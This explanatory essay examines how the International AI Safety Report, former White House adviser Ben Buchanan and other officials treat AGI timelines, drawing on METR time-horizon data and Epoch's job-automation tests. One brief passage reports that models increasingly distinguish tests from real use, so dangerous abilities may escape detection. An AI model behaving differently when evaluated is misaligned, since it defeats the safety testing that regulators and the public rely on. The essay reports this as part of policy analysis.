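# How government officials and the International AI Safety Report treat AGI timelines

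## Who speaks for governments on AGI, and what the term means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task a human can do. Nobody can say with confidence when it will arrive, or whether it will. Governments still have to plan, because decisions about schools, power stations and the testing of AI models depend on whether AGI is three years away or thirty. Officials and their expert advisers have handled this uncertainty in three ways. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that governments commissioned in 2023, gives a wide range of possible futures and no date. Ben Buchanan, formerly the special adviser on AI in Joe Biden's White House, said in March 2025 that AGI or something like it was likely during Donald Trump's presidency. In policy documents, British and American officials have mostly relied on a timeline without stating one.

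The latest edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early on thin evidence may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. An AGI timeline, meaning a view about when AGI will arrive, bears on this dilemma because it is partly a view about how long a government can safely wait. Two more years of study would use up little of the available time if AGI is decades away, but most of it if AGI is three years away.

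### AGI and general-purpose AI

Every full edition of the Report has a glossary entry for AGI with the same core definition: AI that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), called AGI a "potential future" system and noted that a number of AI companies have publicly said they aim to build it and that the term has no universally accepted precise definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) kept "potential future" but dropped both remarks. The 2026 edition (Bengio et al., 2026) replaced "potential future" with "hypothetical", which is slightly less committal about whether AGI will exist, but it also reworded much of the glossary, so the change may mean nothing.

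What counts as AGI under this definition depends heavily on the phrase "almost all" and on whether the machine has to match an average person or a specialist, which the definition doesn't specify. "Cognitive tasks" is somewhat clearer. In the 2026 glossary, it covers processing information, solving problems, making decisions and thinking creatively, but not physical tasks, so AGI in this sense would not need a robot's body.

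An AI system might do most of the work people do at a computer, including writing software, drafting contracts, analysing data and answering specialist science questions, yet miscount the objects in a photograph and fail to recover from a basic slip halfway through a long job. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" and give both of these failures as examples. The imagined system is AGI if "almost all" is read loosely, since it fails at few tasks, but not if the phrase is read strictly, because counting objects is a cognitive task that a small child can do.

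Suppose engineers build this system in 2028 and need until 2033 to remove the last of its simple failures. Two forecasters who agree on those facts could still give dates for AGI five years apart, only because they define the term differently. Side by side, the two dates would look like a disagreement about technology. Buchanan's qualification, AGI *or something like it*, leaves similar room for different definitions.

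Which reading matters more depends on the official's concern. A labour minister should probably care about the 2028 system, because employers could use it for most office work even if it can't count objects in a photograph. For someone deciding whether to let AI run a power grid unsupervised, the remaining failures may be all that matters.

The Report's own subject, general-purpose AI, is broader and less contentious than AGI. The 2026 glossary defines it as models or systems that "can perform a variety of tasks", in contrast to those specialised for one function or domain. The definition sets no level of skill, so a chatbot that does many things badly qualifies. It also covers models that few people would consider close to AGI, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. The Report includes AlphaFold 3 because researchers can adapt such models to several related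 tasks.

In the 2025 edition, Bengio explains that the Report focuses on general-purpose AI because it had advanced particularly fast and its risks were less studied and understood than those of other kinds of AI. General-purpose systems also already exist, so there are experiments on them to review, whereas a review of AGI research would have to consist mostly of arguments about the future. The scope includes future systems more capable than today's, and AGI would be one of those if anyone built it. The writers can therefore discuss very capable AI without deciding at what point it becomes AGI. Bengio conceded in the interim edition, however, that the variety of AI systems makes any subgroup hard to define. In choosing this subject, the writers set aside the question of when AGI will arrive.

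### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed to support the Report's creation. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, has chaired it from the start.

Bengio's team published the interim edition in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, and the first full Report in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim edition and 96 to the full Report. The writing period for the full Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, the AI company OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which did far better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming and reasoning. The results came too late for the main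 text, so Bengio added a note about them at the front.

AI was changing too fast for an annual report, so in October 2025 the team issued the first of two shorter Key Updates, on capabilities and their implications for risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in this *International AI Safety Report* update that significant changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks. The chair and lead writers made the same case to a wider audience in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, writing that abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates". The second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). The second full Report came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a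 summit in India (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). By December 2026 its evidence was at least a year old.

For the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of an Expert Advisory Panel. Some nominees were officials. The United States nominated Saif M. Khan of its Commerce Department, and Britain nominated the chief scientific adviser of its technology department. Others were not officials, including Japan's nominee, who worked for Sony, and Chile's, who worked for a university.

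The panel's members give technical feedback on a draft, as do senior academics, civil society groups and companies, but the writers decide which feedback to take up. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, still thought the tone of the interim edition was "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. The team printed his objection at the back of the report. Bengio kept companies out of the process for that edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but by 2026 some of the firms trying to build AGI were commenting on drafts. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

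The independent writers, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content of every full edition. They recommend no policies. According to a disclaimer in the 2025 edition, the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor, or any government that supported the work. The 2026 edition softens this to "does not necessarily represent".

The Report is good evidence of what governments have been told about AI, but weak evidence of what any of them believes about AGI timelines. There is a case for treating it as an official document, since governments asked for it, the British state owns the copyright, and ministers have written forewords to each full edition. Bengio and the lead writers also described it in their *Transformer* article as having the "backing" of 30 countries. But the forewords are the only pages that ministers signed, and none of them mentions the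 term AGI or gives a date for it.

Nobody can cite the 2026 Report as an American position. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a summary on Bengio's website, lists 29 nations among the panel's nominators, and the United States is not one of them. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (Equitable Futures, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on reporting by TIME, gives Bengio's explanation that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He called the decision largely symbolic, and TIME could not establish whether the administration objected to the content or was pulling back from international cooperation.

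Britain, by contrast, helps to run the project through a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that mainly tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. AISI shares the Report's secretariat with Mila, the Quebec AI research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. For the 2026 edition, AISI supplied nine of the secretariat's named staff and Mila supplied five. The secretariat supports the writers, and for the interim edition it also worked with Bengio to bring panel members to a consensus. AISI has separately made a statement about AGI under its own name, which, unlike the Report, can be attributed to part of the British government.

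The Report is separate from the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but the two are easy to confuse because Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Its preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt. The panel also restated the evidence dilemma in nearly the same terms as the Report.

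### Four kinds of official statement

Press coverage of AGI timelines often fails to distinguish between syntheses of expert opinion, individuals' forecasts, scenarios and planning assumptions. Any of these can come from someone with a government title or carry a government's logo, but they commit the government to very different degrees.

The Report is a synthesis of expert opinion, so it collects what researchers have found and sets out where they disagree. It can describe some experts who expect a development within a few years and others who expect it in several decades, without taking a side. A journalist who quotes only the near end of that range, under a headline about what governments now expect, presents a disagreement as a prediction. A government that nominated a panel member has agreed to let the assessment go ahead and to have someone comment on the draft. It has not adopted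 the findings, though it will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about them.

Only the person who makes an individual forecast answers for it. Buchanan had left office when he made his, so it bound neither the administration he had served nor the one that replaced it, but it is useful as evidence of how someone who had worked on AI policy inside the White House was thinking. A serving official's forecast is more awkward, because listeners will reasonably wonder whether a minister is speaking for the cabinet. Unless colleagues adopt the forecast, it remains a personal one. The same person can also move between summarising others' views and giving their own. Bengio's note on o3 gives his own view in the opening pages of a document that otherwise summarises everybody's. In it he admitted that the model had achieved a breakthrough on a test that he, like many experts, had until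 recently thought out of reach.

Scenarios describe possible futures so that planners can consider how they would respond to each. The 2026 Report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. These are not intergovernmental predictions, though the OECD's name can make them look that way. The Report also includes forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute. Unlike the scenarios, these forecasts make claims about what will happen, so events can prove them wrong. A government that publishes a scenario in which AGI arrives by 2030 has committed itself to considering that possibility, but it has not called it likely and may have no plan for it.

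A planning assumption is the view of the future that a policy relies on, whether or not anyone wrote it down. For example, a minister who funds a ten-year scheme to train junior programmers assumes that employers will still want them in ten years, and therefore that AI will not have taken over most of their work by then. She assumes this even if the scheme's paperwork never mentions AGI. This kind of statement commits a government most, because money, staff and sometimes legislation follow from it and are hard to reverse. It is also the hardest to identify, because an outsider has to infer it from the policy, the minister can deny having made it, and another department may be spending public money on the opposite assumption.

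## The International AI Safety Report: a wide range and no date

Both full editions of the Report come closest to an AGI timeline in their sections on future capabilities. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years, and that both expert opinion and the available evidence supported each possibility. They did not assign probabilities to these possibilities or give a date for human-level AI. They also reported that some experts thought risks such as large-scale job losses and AI-enabled biological attacks were decades away, while others thought AI could cause societal-scale harm within a few years.

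A statement that allows for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress is very hard to prove wrong. Most of its value is in the reasons given for the disagreement.

### Can scaling reach human-level AI?

The disagreement is largely about scaling, which means improving AI by using more computing power ("compute") and data. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe "substantial disagreement" over whether developers can reach broadly human-level AI on most cognitive tasks by scaling up training and refining existing techniques. That target is close to the Report's definition of AGI, so the question is whether AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough. If existing techniques are enough, the date of AGI depends mainly on money, chips and electricity, which analysts can project. Conceptual breakthroughs are harder to project because they are rare and data on them is scarce.

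People who think scaling could be enough point to "scaling laws", measured relationships in which a model's errors at predicting the next word fall steadily as developers add compute. These relationships have held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute. Supporters also note that early language models such as GPT-1 could rarely produce a coherent paragraph, and that larger models overcame this and many other limitations.

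Sceptics reply that current systems rely at least partly on memorised patterns and lack common sense, causal reasoning and an understanding of the physical world. The 2025 edition gives the example of a model that has read that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany but cannot always say who the ninth Chancellor was. A person who had learned this fact could answer the question. On this view, more compute will make such failures rarer but will not remove their cause.

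Neither case is conclusive. Predicting the next word is only a proxy for useful ability, and a scaling law may not hold beyond the range in which researchers have tested it. Specific abilities can also appear suddenly, as when models of a certain size became able to add large numbers if prompted to work step by step. The sceptics' evidence of memorisation does not rule out reasoning, since a model can do both, and some models have solved olympiad problems whose solutions were not in their training data. The sceptics' examples are also a weak basis for planning, because a list of current failures does not show which ones will remain as models are scaled up.

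### What the writers could project

Compute is easier to forecast than ability. Developers had been increasing the compute behind their largest training runs about fourfold a year. If that continued, Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025, the largest runs would use about 100 times as much compute as those of 2023 by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Both figures are rounded, since three years of fourfold growth gives 64 and seven years gives about 16,000. Bengio and colleagues also estimated that better algorithms tripled training efficiency each year, which would add a further gain of about 27 times by the end of 2026. Together, the two trends would give developers the equivalent of roughly 2,700 times the 2023 compute, but nobody knows how much closer that would bring them to human-level AI.

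The International AI Safety Report judged this growth feasible until about 2030 and less likely afterwards, as data, chips, capital and local power supplies ran short. Its estimate of the power needed for the largest training runs of 2030 rose from 1 to 5 gigawatts in the 2025 edition to 4 to 16 gigawatts in the 2026 edition, which still judged that the electricity could be found. The 2026 edition also gives two figures for the growth in training compute by 2030, 125-fold in its key points and about 3,000-fold in the main text, which differ by a factor of more than 20. At the fivefold annual growth it assumes, the first figure equals three years of growth and the second equals five.

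Bengio's late note on OpenAI's o3 model is also relevant to the scaling dispute. He wrote that the results were evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even accelerate. They suggested that "inference scaling", giving a trained model more compute to work on a particular problem, could overcome some earlier limitations. Developers therefore had a second way to use compute if larger training runs began to yield smaller gains. He cautioned that there was no public information about o3's real-world abilities, particularly on open-ended tasks. The note leans towards the faster end of the range, but the main text kept the same range.

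The Key Update of October 2025 dealt mainly with what AI could already do, and its highlights contain no forecast of when AGI will arrive. Bengio and colleagues credited much of the past year's progress to training that rewards models for correct answers and to inference scaling. They also reported the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. On a set of software and reasoning tasks, it rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year.

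The same update also contains plenty of evidence that supports sceptics. On a programming test designed to exclude questions that models had already seen, the best model without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. In another study, reasoning models' scores fell by up to 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. Success rates on realistic workplace tasks were still low, so AI that could do two hours of a programmer's work on a benchmark might be much less useful in an office.

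### Four scenarios for 2030

The February 2026 edition replaced the three speeds with four scenarios developed with the OECD. No further Key Update appears to have been published by early December 2026, which would make these scenarios the Report's latest statement on future progress.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
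| Progress slows | The work of a useful assistant, including longer computer tasks, but without a robust ability to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take people a month, under high-level human direction | Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, in pursuit of broad goals and with learning on the job | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

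The International AI Safety Report calls all four scenarios plausible and attaches no probabilities to them. In the first two, existing methods reach their limits after 2025, or investors see falling returns and invest less. The third requires continued scaling and new algorithms. The fourth also requires major breakthroughs and AI that contributes increasingly to its own development.

The fourth scenario comes very close to the Report's glossary definition of AGI, though its description doesn't use the term. In it, AI matches or surpasses humans in cognitive tasks but mostly lags behind them in physical tasks, which the definition excludes. The Report therefore treats AGI by 2030 as plausible, but it also considers a plateau plausible.

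The edition does give probabilities for a narrower question, taken from a pilot study that is apparently *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in two years. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These are not probabilities of AGI, because progress could triple in speed without reaching AGI, or reach it by 2035 at the current speed.

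### Checking the trend against 2026

Time horizons offer a rough test of the scenarios. To measure one, METR gives AI agents software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve relating that time to the agents' success rate. The 2026 edition reports that the best 50% time horizon of 2025 was 2.5 hours and that the doubling time is about seven months. At that rate, counting from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the horizon would double a little over twice by November 2026, to about 11 hours.

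The actual figure was more than twice as high. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's finding that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 2.5 to 27 hours in fifteen months implies a doubling roughly every 4.4 months, slower than METR's estimate but still much faster than the Report's trend.

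The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks. METR (2026) expanded the original set in January, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. The November figure comes from a newer set with longer and harder tasks. The Report's projection also used an 80% success rate, at which the time horizon in 2025 was only about 30 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to a little over two hours by November 2026, so the 27-hour figure is not directly comparable with the projection.

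Still, the faster growth is probably real. In March, Cotra (2026) extended the old trend from a newer model with a horizon of about five hours and got somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but it would shift earlier and later horizons together, so it would not by itself create a faster trend.

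But doublings don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from 2.5 to 27 hours is more impressive than the one in the Key Update, which started at 18 minutes and so fell partly within this easy range.

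On well-specified software tasks, 2026 looks like the third or fourth scenario. Progress has not stalled at the time given in the stall scenario, and a slowdown would have to start from a higher level than the Report's trend implied. Starting from 27 hours, task length would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in about September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and by mid-2028 even at the older seven-month rate. But these are the lengths of tasks that AI completes half the time, whereas the third scenario describes AI that can successfully do many kinds of professional work.

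It is much less clear whether progress is as fast outside such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic checking makes it easier to train AI on code and mathematics than on work where success is hard to define.

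Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compared an extrapolation of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. The companies' data gave about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, which are 133 and 177 times lower. Naam also discusses the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some tasks in the data may be impossible. Those points could narrow the gap, but to close it they would have to account for a factor of more than 100. If he is even roughly right, the trend still shows fast improvement but is of little use for predicting when AI could take over a researcher's job.

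### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The fourth scenario differs from the third largely in whether AI accelerates its own development. The evidence in the 2026 edition was mixed. AI agents beat human experts at two-hour research engineering tasks but had lower success rates on eight-hour ones. In another study, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them by 19%.

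Stronger evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's internal data. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which quotes coverage in The Verge, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) The forecasters in the pilot study had considered a tripling, which is at the top of this range, but their baseline was different and they were judging the whole field's progress.

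A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and had them make a training script run faster. Participants using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot tested a single task and compared the models only with each other, so it can't show how much either helped relative to working without AI.

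It is less clear whether the same thing is happening at other companies. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying. But in the internal data that Naam cites, AI at OpenAI and Google could complete tasks of only about ten minutes with 80% success, so people there probably still had to direct most of the research.

Anthropic's acceleration is therefore not yet evidence that the whole industry is accelerating. The third scenario is better supported than the fourth, though the fourth is more credible than it was when the Report came out in February.

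### The evidence dilemma

The Report gives governments no date to plan around, but it offers the "evidence dilemma" as a way to think about the uncertainty. Governments must choose between acting on thin evidence and risking waiting too long. The dilemma rests on two premises: AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, and evidence about its risks takes longer to arrive. Officials will therefore often have to decide before they have good evidence. According to the 2025 edition, waiting is also dangerous because a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce a risk at all.

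This argument only requires fast progress to be a serious possibility, which people with very different AGI timelines can accept. Even if AGI is far off, AI well short of it could still help someone carry out a cyberattack.

In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a partial solution. Companies and governments were developing early warning systems and rules that trigger specific protections when new evidence of risk appears. For example, a government might decide in advance that a developer must add safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The rule imposes little burden if that ability never appears, and if it does, officials don't have to draft the rule in an emergency. Other frameworks require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, so a company without that evidence has to delay the release rather than expose the public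 to the risk.

Both approaches rely on good tests. The 2026 edition warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. A trigger that depends on evidence of that ability would then not go off before release.

One objection to the dilemma is that companies are keeping some of the missing evidence private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena the company, and Naam, who is far more sceptical about rapid progress, also wants AI companies to publish more of their data. If they are right, governments could compel disclosure rather than choose between regulating early and waiting.

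Disclosure would help, but it would not resolve the dilemma. METR's researchers saw the unredacted material and still reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that they and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to put it together. Officials with the same documents would probably be no more certain, but they would learn about an acceleration sooner. If progress slowed instead, a disclosure rule would have been much less burdensome than most other early measures.

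## Ben Buchanan: AGI or something like it during Trump's presidency

Ben Buchanan came much closer than the Report to naming a date. He worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025 and, as special adviser for AI, coordinated the Biden administration's actions on the technology, according to a short Harvard biography, *Ben Buchanan*. He is now an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University. On 4 March 2025, about six weeks after the administration ended, he appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, in an episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming".

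Buchanan expected extraordinarily capable AI systems in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", which ends in January 2029. He disliked the term AGI and doubted that AI would quite meet the strict definition in about four years, but he expected something like AGI, able to replace people in cognitively demanding jobs.

On the strict definition, Buchanan was if anything doubtful that AGI would arrive under Trump. The headline omits this and attributes a former official's opinion to "the government". Klein's own version was firmer and earlier. He spoke of perhaps the most transformative technology in human history arriving in two to three years, which from March 2025 means between March 2027 and March 2028. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, wrote that Buchanan considered "transformative AI" likely before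 the end of the decade, which is a slightly later deadline and uses a different term.

Buchanan's forecast is hard to score, even in his own words. "Quite likely" could mean 60% or 90%, so he would not be proven wrong if neither AGI nor something like it existed in 2029, and he set no test for what counts as "something like" AGI. His claim about demanding jobs is the most concrete and the easiest to compare with evidence.

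### What he based it on

Buchanan based his view mainly on the trend in AI progress, which he had watched from inside the government. He had no commercial reason to promote AI, unlike most of the people then predicting AGI within a few years, who ran or worked for firms that were raising money to build it.

Buchanan also predicted one trend correctly. In late 2025 he told Jordan Schneider, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that he had become convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power would drive AI progress. He said he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that American policy should focus on computing power rather than data. Few people in government cared about AI at the time. But predicting that more computing power will keep making AI better is easier than predicting when AI will be good enough to do a lawyer's job.

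The evidence Buchanan named to ChinaTalk was all public: the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic, the release of GPT-3 the same year, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system that discovers algorithms. The Biden administration did have some private information, since it had used the Defense Production Act to make companies hand over the results of their safety tests, but nothing suggests that Buchanan relied on it. He did not hint that the results were alarming, and he argued from trends that anyone could extrapolate. For almost all of his time in the White House, staff could not use these models on government computers, even unclassified ones, so in that respect he knew less about them than an ordinary subscriber.

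Buchanan's description of AlphaEvolve is a reason for some caution. He called it the best evidence so far of AI helping to build better AI, and said it had found a way to do matrix multiplication, a core operation in training, 23% better. The 23% was a speed-up of one piece of the code that trains Google's Gemini models, and it cut their total training time by about 1%. This is still AI improving AI, but on a much smaller scale than he implied. Buchanan acknowledges that he never had the deepest technical knowledge in the field and says his strength was explaining AI to people like the president.

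By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan was also advising Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies, which he disclosed. This stake in the industry makes his later statements less independent, but it doesn't discredit what he said in March.

### Marcus on the forecast

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, replied within days in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He put the chance of AGI in the next two to three years at "almost zero". He was mostly criticizing Klein, and on the strict definition of AGI, his view was close to Buchanan's.

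Marcus argued that AI still lacked several abilities that AGI would need. It could not reliably apply an abstract rule to cases unlike its training data, reason over abstractions, keep track of individuals and their properties without making things up, or understand complex sentence structure. He had published the same list in 2001, and he thought nobody had since found a principled solution to any of the problems on it. He thought developers could in principle solve them all at once, or that AGI might never be built, but he considered a long slog far more plausible, with some problems solved in two or three years and others taking longer.

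Marcus gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini model, which often failed to multiply very long numbers, such as a 20-digit number by a 19-digit one. A good calculator gets these right every time. One could object that people cannot do this in their heads either, and that a sensible person would use a calculator. Marcus answers that arithmetic is just a clean way to test whether a system has learned a general rule or has merely absorbed many examples. That is a fair point about intelligence, but it matters less to an employer, who will not care how an AI accountant multiplies if it uses the right tool and the accounts are correct. So the example counts against AGI in the strict sense more than against Buchanan's looser forecast.

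Marcus also complained that Klein and Buchanan had ignored signs of a slowdown. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had taken more than two years and received mixed reviews. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was 15 times the size of its predecessor and, in his telling, widely thought disappointing. Many researchers shared his doubts about scaling. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was about AGI in general and whether scaling would ever produce it, so the result doesn't show how many of them would have rejected Buchanan's weaker claim.

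The evidence of a slowdown looks much weaker now that time horizons on software tasks have grown so fast. His prediction of a slog has held up better.

He did praise Buchanan's call for "intellectual humility", which he took as a gentle rebuke to Klein's certainty about timing. Klein emailed him to suggest that Buchanan meant humility about what to do. Klein was almost certainly right, because Buchanan immediately added that officials need some understanding of what they are doing before they take policy action.

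### If it is so close, why do so little?

Buchanan made the remark in response to Klein, who had objected that Buchanan was describing an enormous change only a few years away, yet the administration had relied on voluntary commitments and asked companies for little beyond safety data. Klein wondered whether anyone could say what the government should do besides restrict chip exports.

Buchanan answered that one could consistently "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology was coming soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He said chip controls were unusual in being clearly worth doing early, and that they gained time. New institutions such as the American AI Safety Institute, he said, would give the next team the means to manage the technology when it came.

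The logic holds up. An official can expect AI to be able to do most of an accountant's work by 2029 and still not know whether to pay for retraining, change the tax system or do nothing. But gaining time is only useful if somebody then uses it, as Buchanan later acknowledged. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States built a lead over China in computing power and wasted it, "we get zero points". To show how light the rule on sharing test results was, he also cited one chief executive's estimate that compliance took about one employee-day a year. This is a good answer to companies that complained about the burden, but for someone who shares Klein's worry, it confirms how little the government had asked for. Trump has since repealed the requirement.

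Lee discussed the same gap in his article. He observed that plenty of people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, but that it is unclear what that would mean in practice. His title suggests that nobody knows. This is awkward for Buchanan, because even policymakers he fully persuaded would still have to ask him what to do. According to Lee, Buchanan had been trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen.

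The AI Now Institute is more hostile, arguing that talk of AGI is itself part of the problem. If AGI seems inevitable, governments have an excuse to do nothing while existing AI affects people's lives, and companies have a reason to demand money, electricity and freedom from regulation. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because any present drawback looks small compared with the cure for cancer or the fix for the climate that AGI will supposedly deliver. It also thinks such talk shifts authority from people who know a field, such as nurses deciding how AI should be used on a ward, to people who know the technology. It cites the Buchanan interview, in which Klein describes a general feeling that government will have to be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI.

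The worry about money has a precedent. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised broad advances in AI and, by the institute's account, failed even on its own terms. A true forecast can be just as useful to a lobbyist as a false one, so none of this shows that Buchanan's forecast is false. The objection also doesn't describe him very well. Marcus, who thought the timeline badly wrong, still credited him with warning that unchecked use of AI could erode people's rights, and with pointing out that safety regulation had been good for the early railways. The objection has more force against officials who cite AGI as a reason to delay rules for AI already in use.

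Buchanan has not publicly changed his date much. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that how good AI would get, and when, was one of the most important open questions. He saw no sign of a slowdown and thought progress might be accelerating, but said he would never advise a nation to bank its entire future on superintelligence. In May 2026 he and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy under Trump, published a joint article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, titled *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I*. They expected AI to get "a lot better" and to speed up its own development, but gave no year. They also complained that Washington lacked urgency and that the country had no strong plan, though fourteen months earlier Buchanan had defended not having a detailed one.

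### Can AI do the jobs yet?

In December 2026, a little over half of the period Buchanan allowed remained. The most direct test of his looser claim comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress and has been trying to automate its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. They did this because benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade and developers sometimes train their models to do well on them. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

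A month later, Hong (2026) reported on six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best public model improved by 17 points within weeks.

A model could score 82%, however, without being able to do 82% of the job. A research report with tidy charts and correct sums may earn most of the marks and still be useless if it misses the main finding, and the models struggled to pick out key findings. They also tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. Marcus made a similar complaint in 2025, noting that even favourable reviews of OpenAI's Deep Research tool found no sign of originality. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch is one small employer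 with unusual work, so its results may not apply to an insurance office, where the tasks are more routine.

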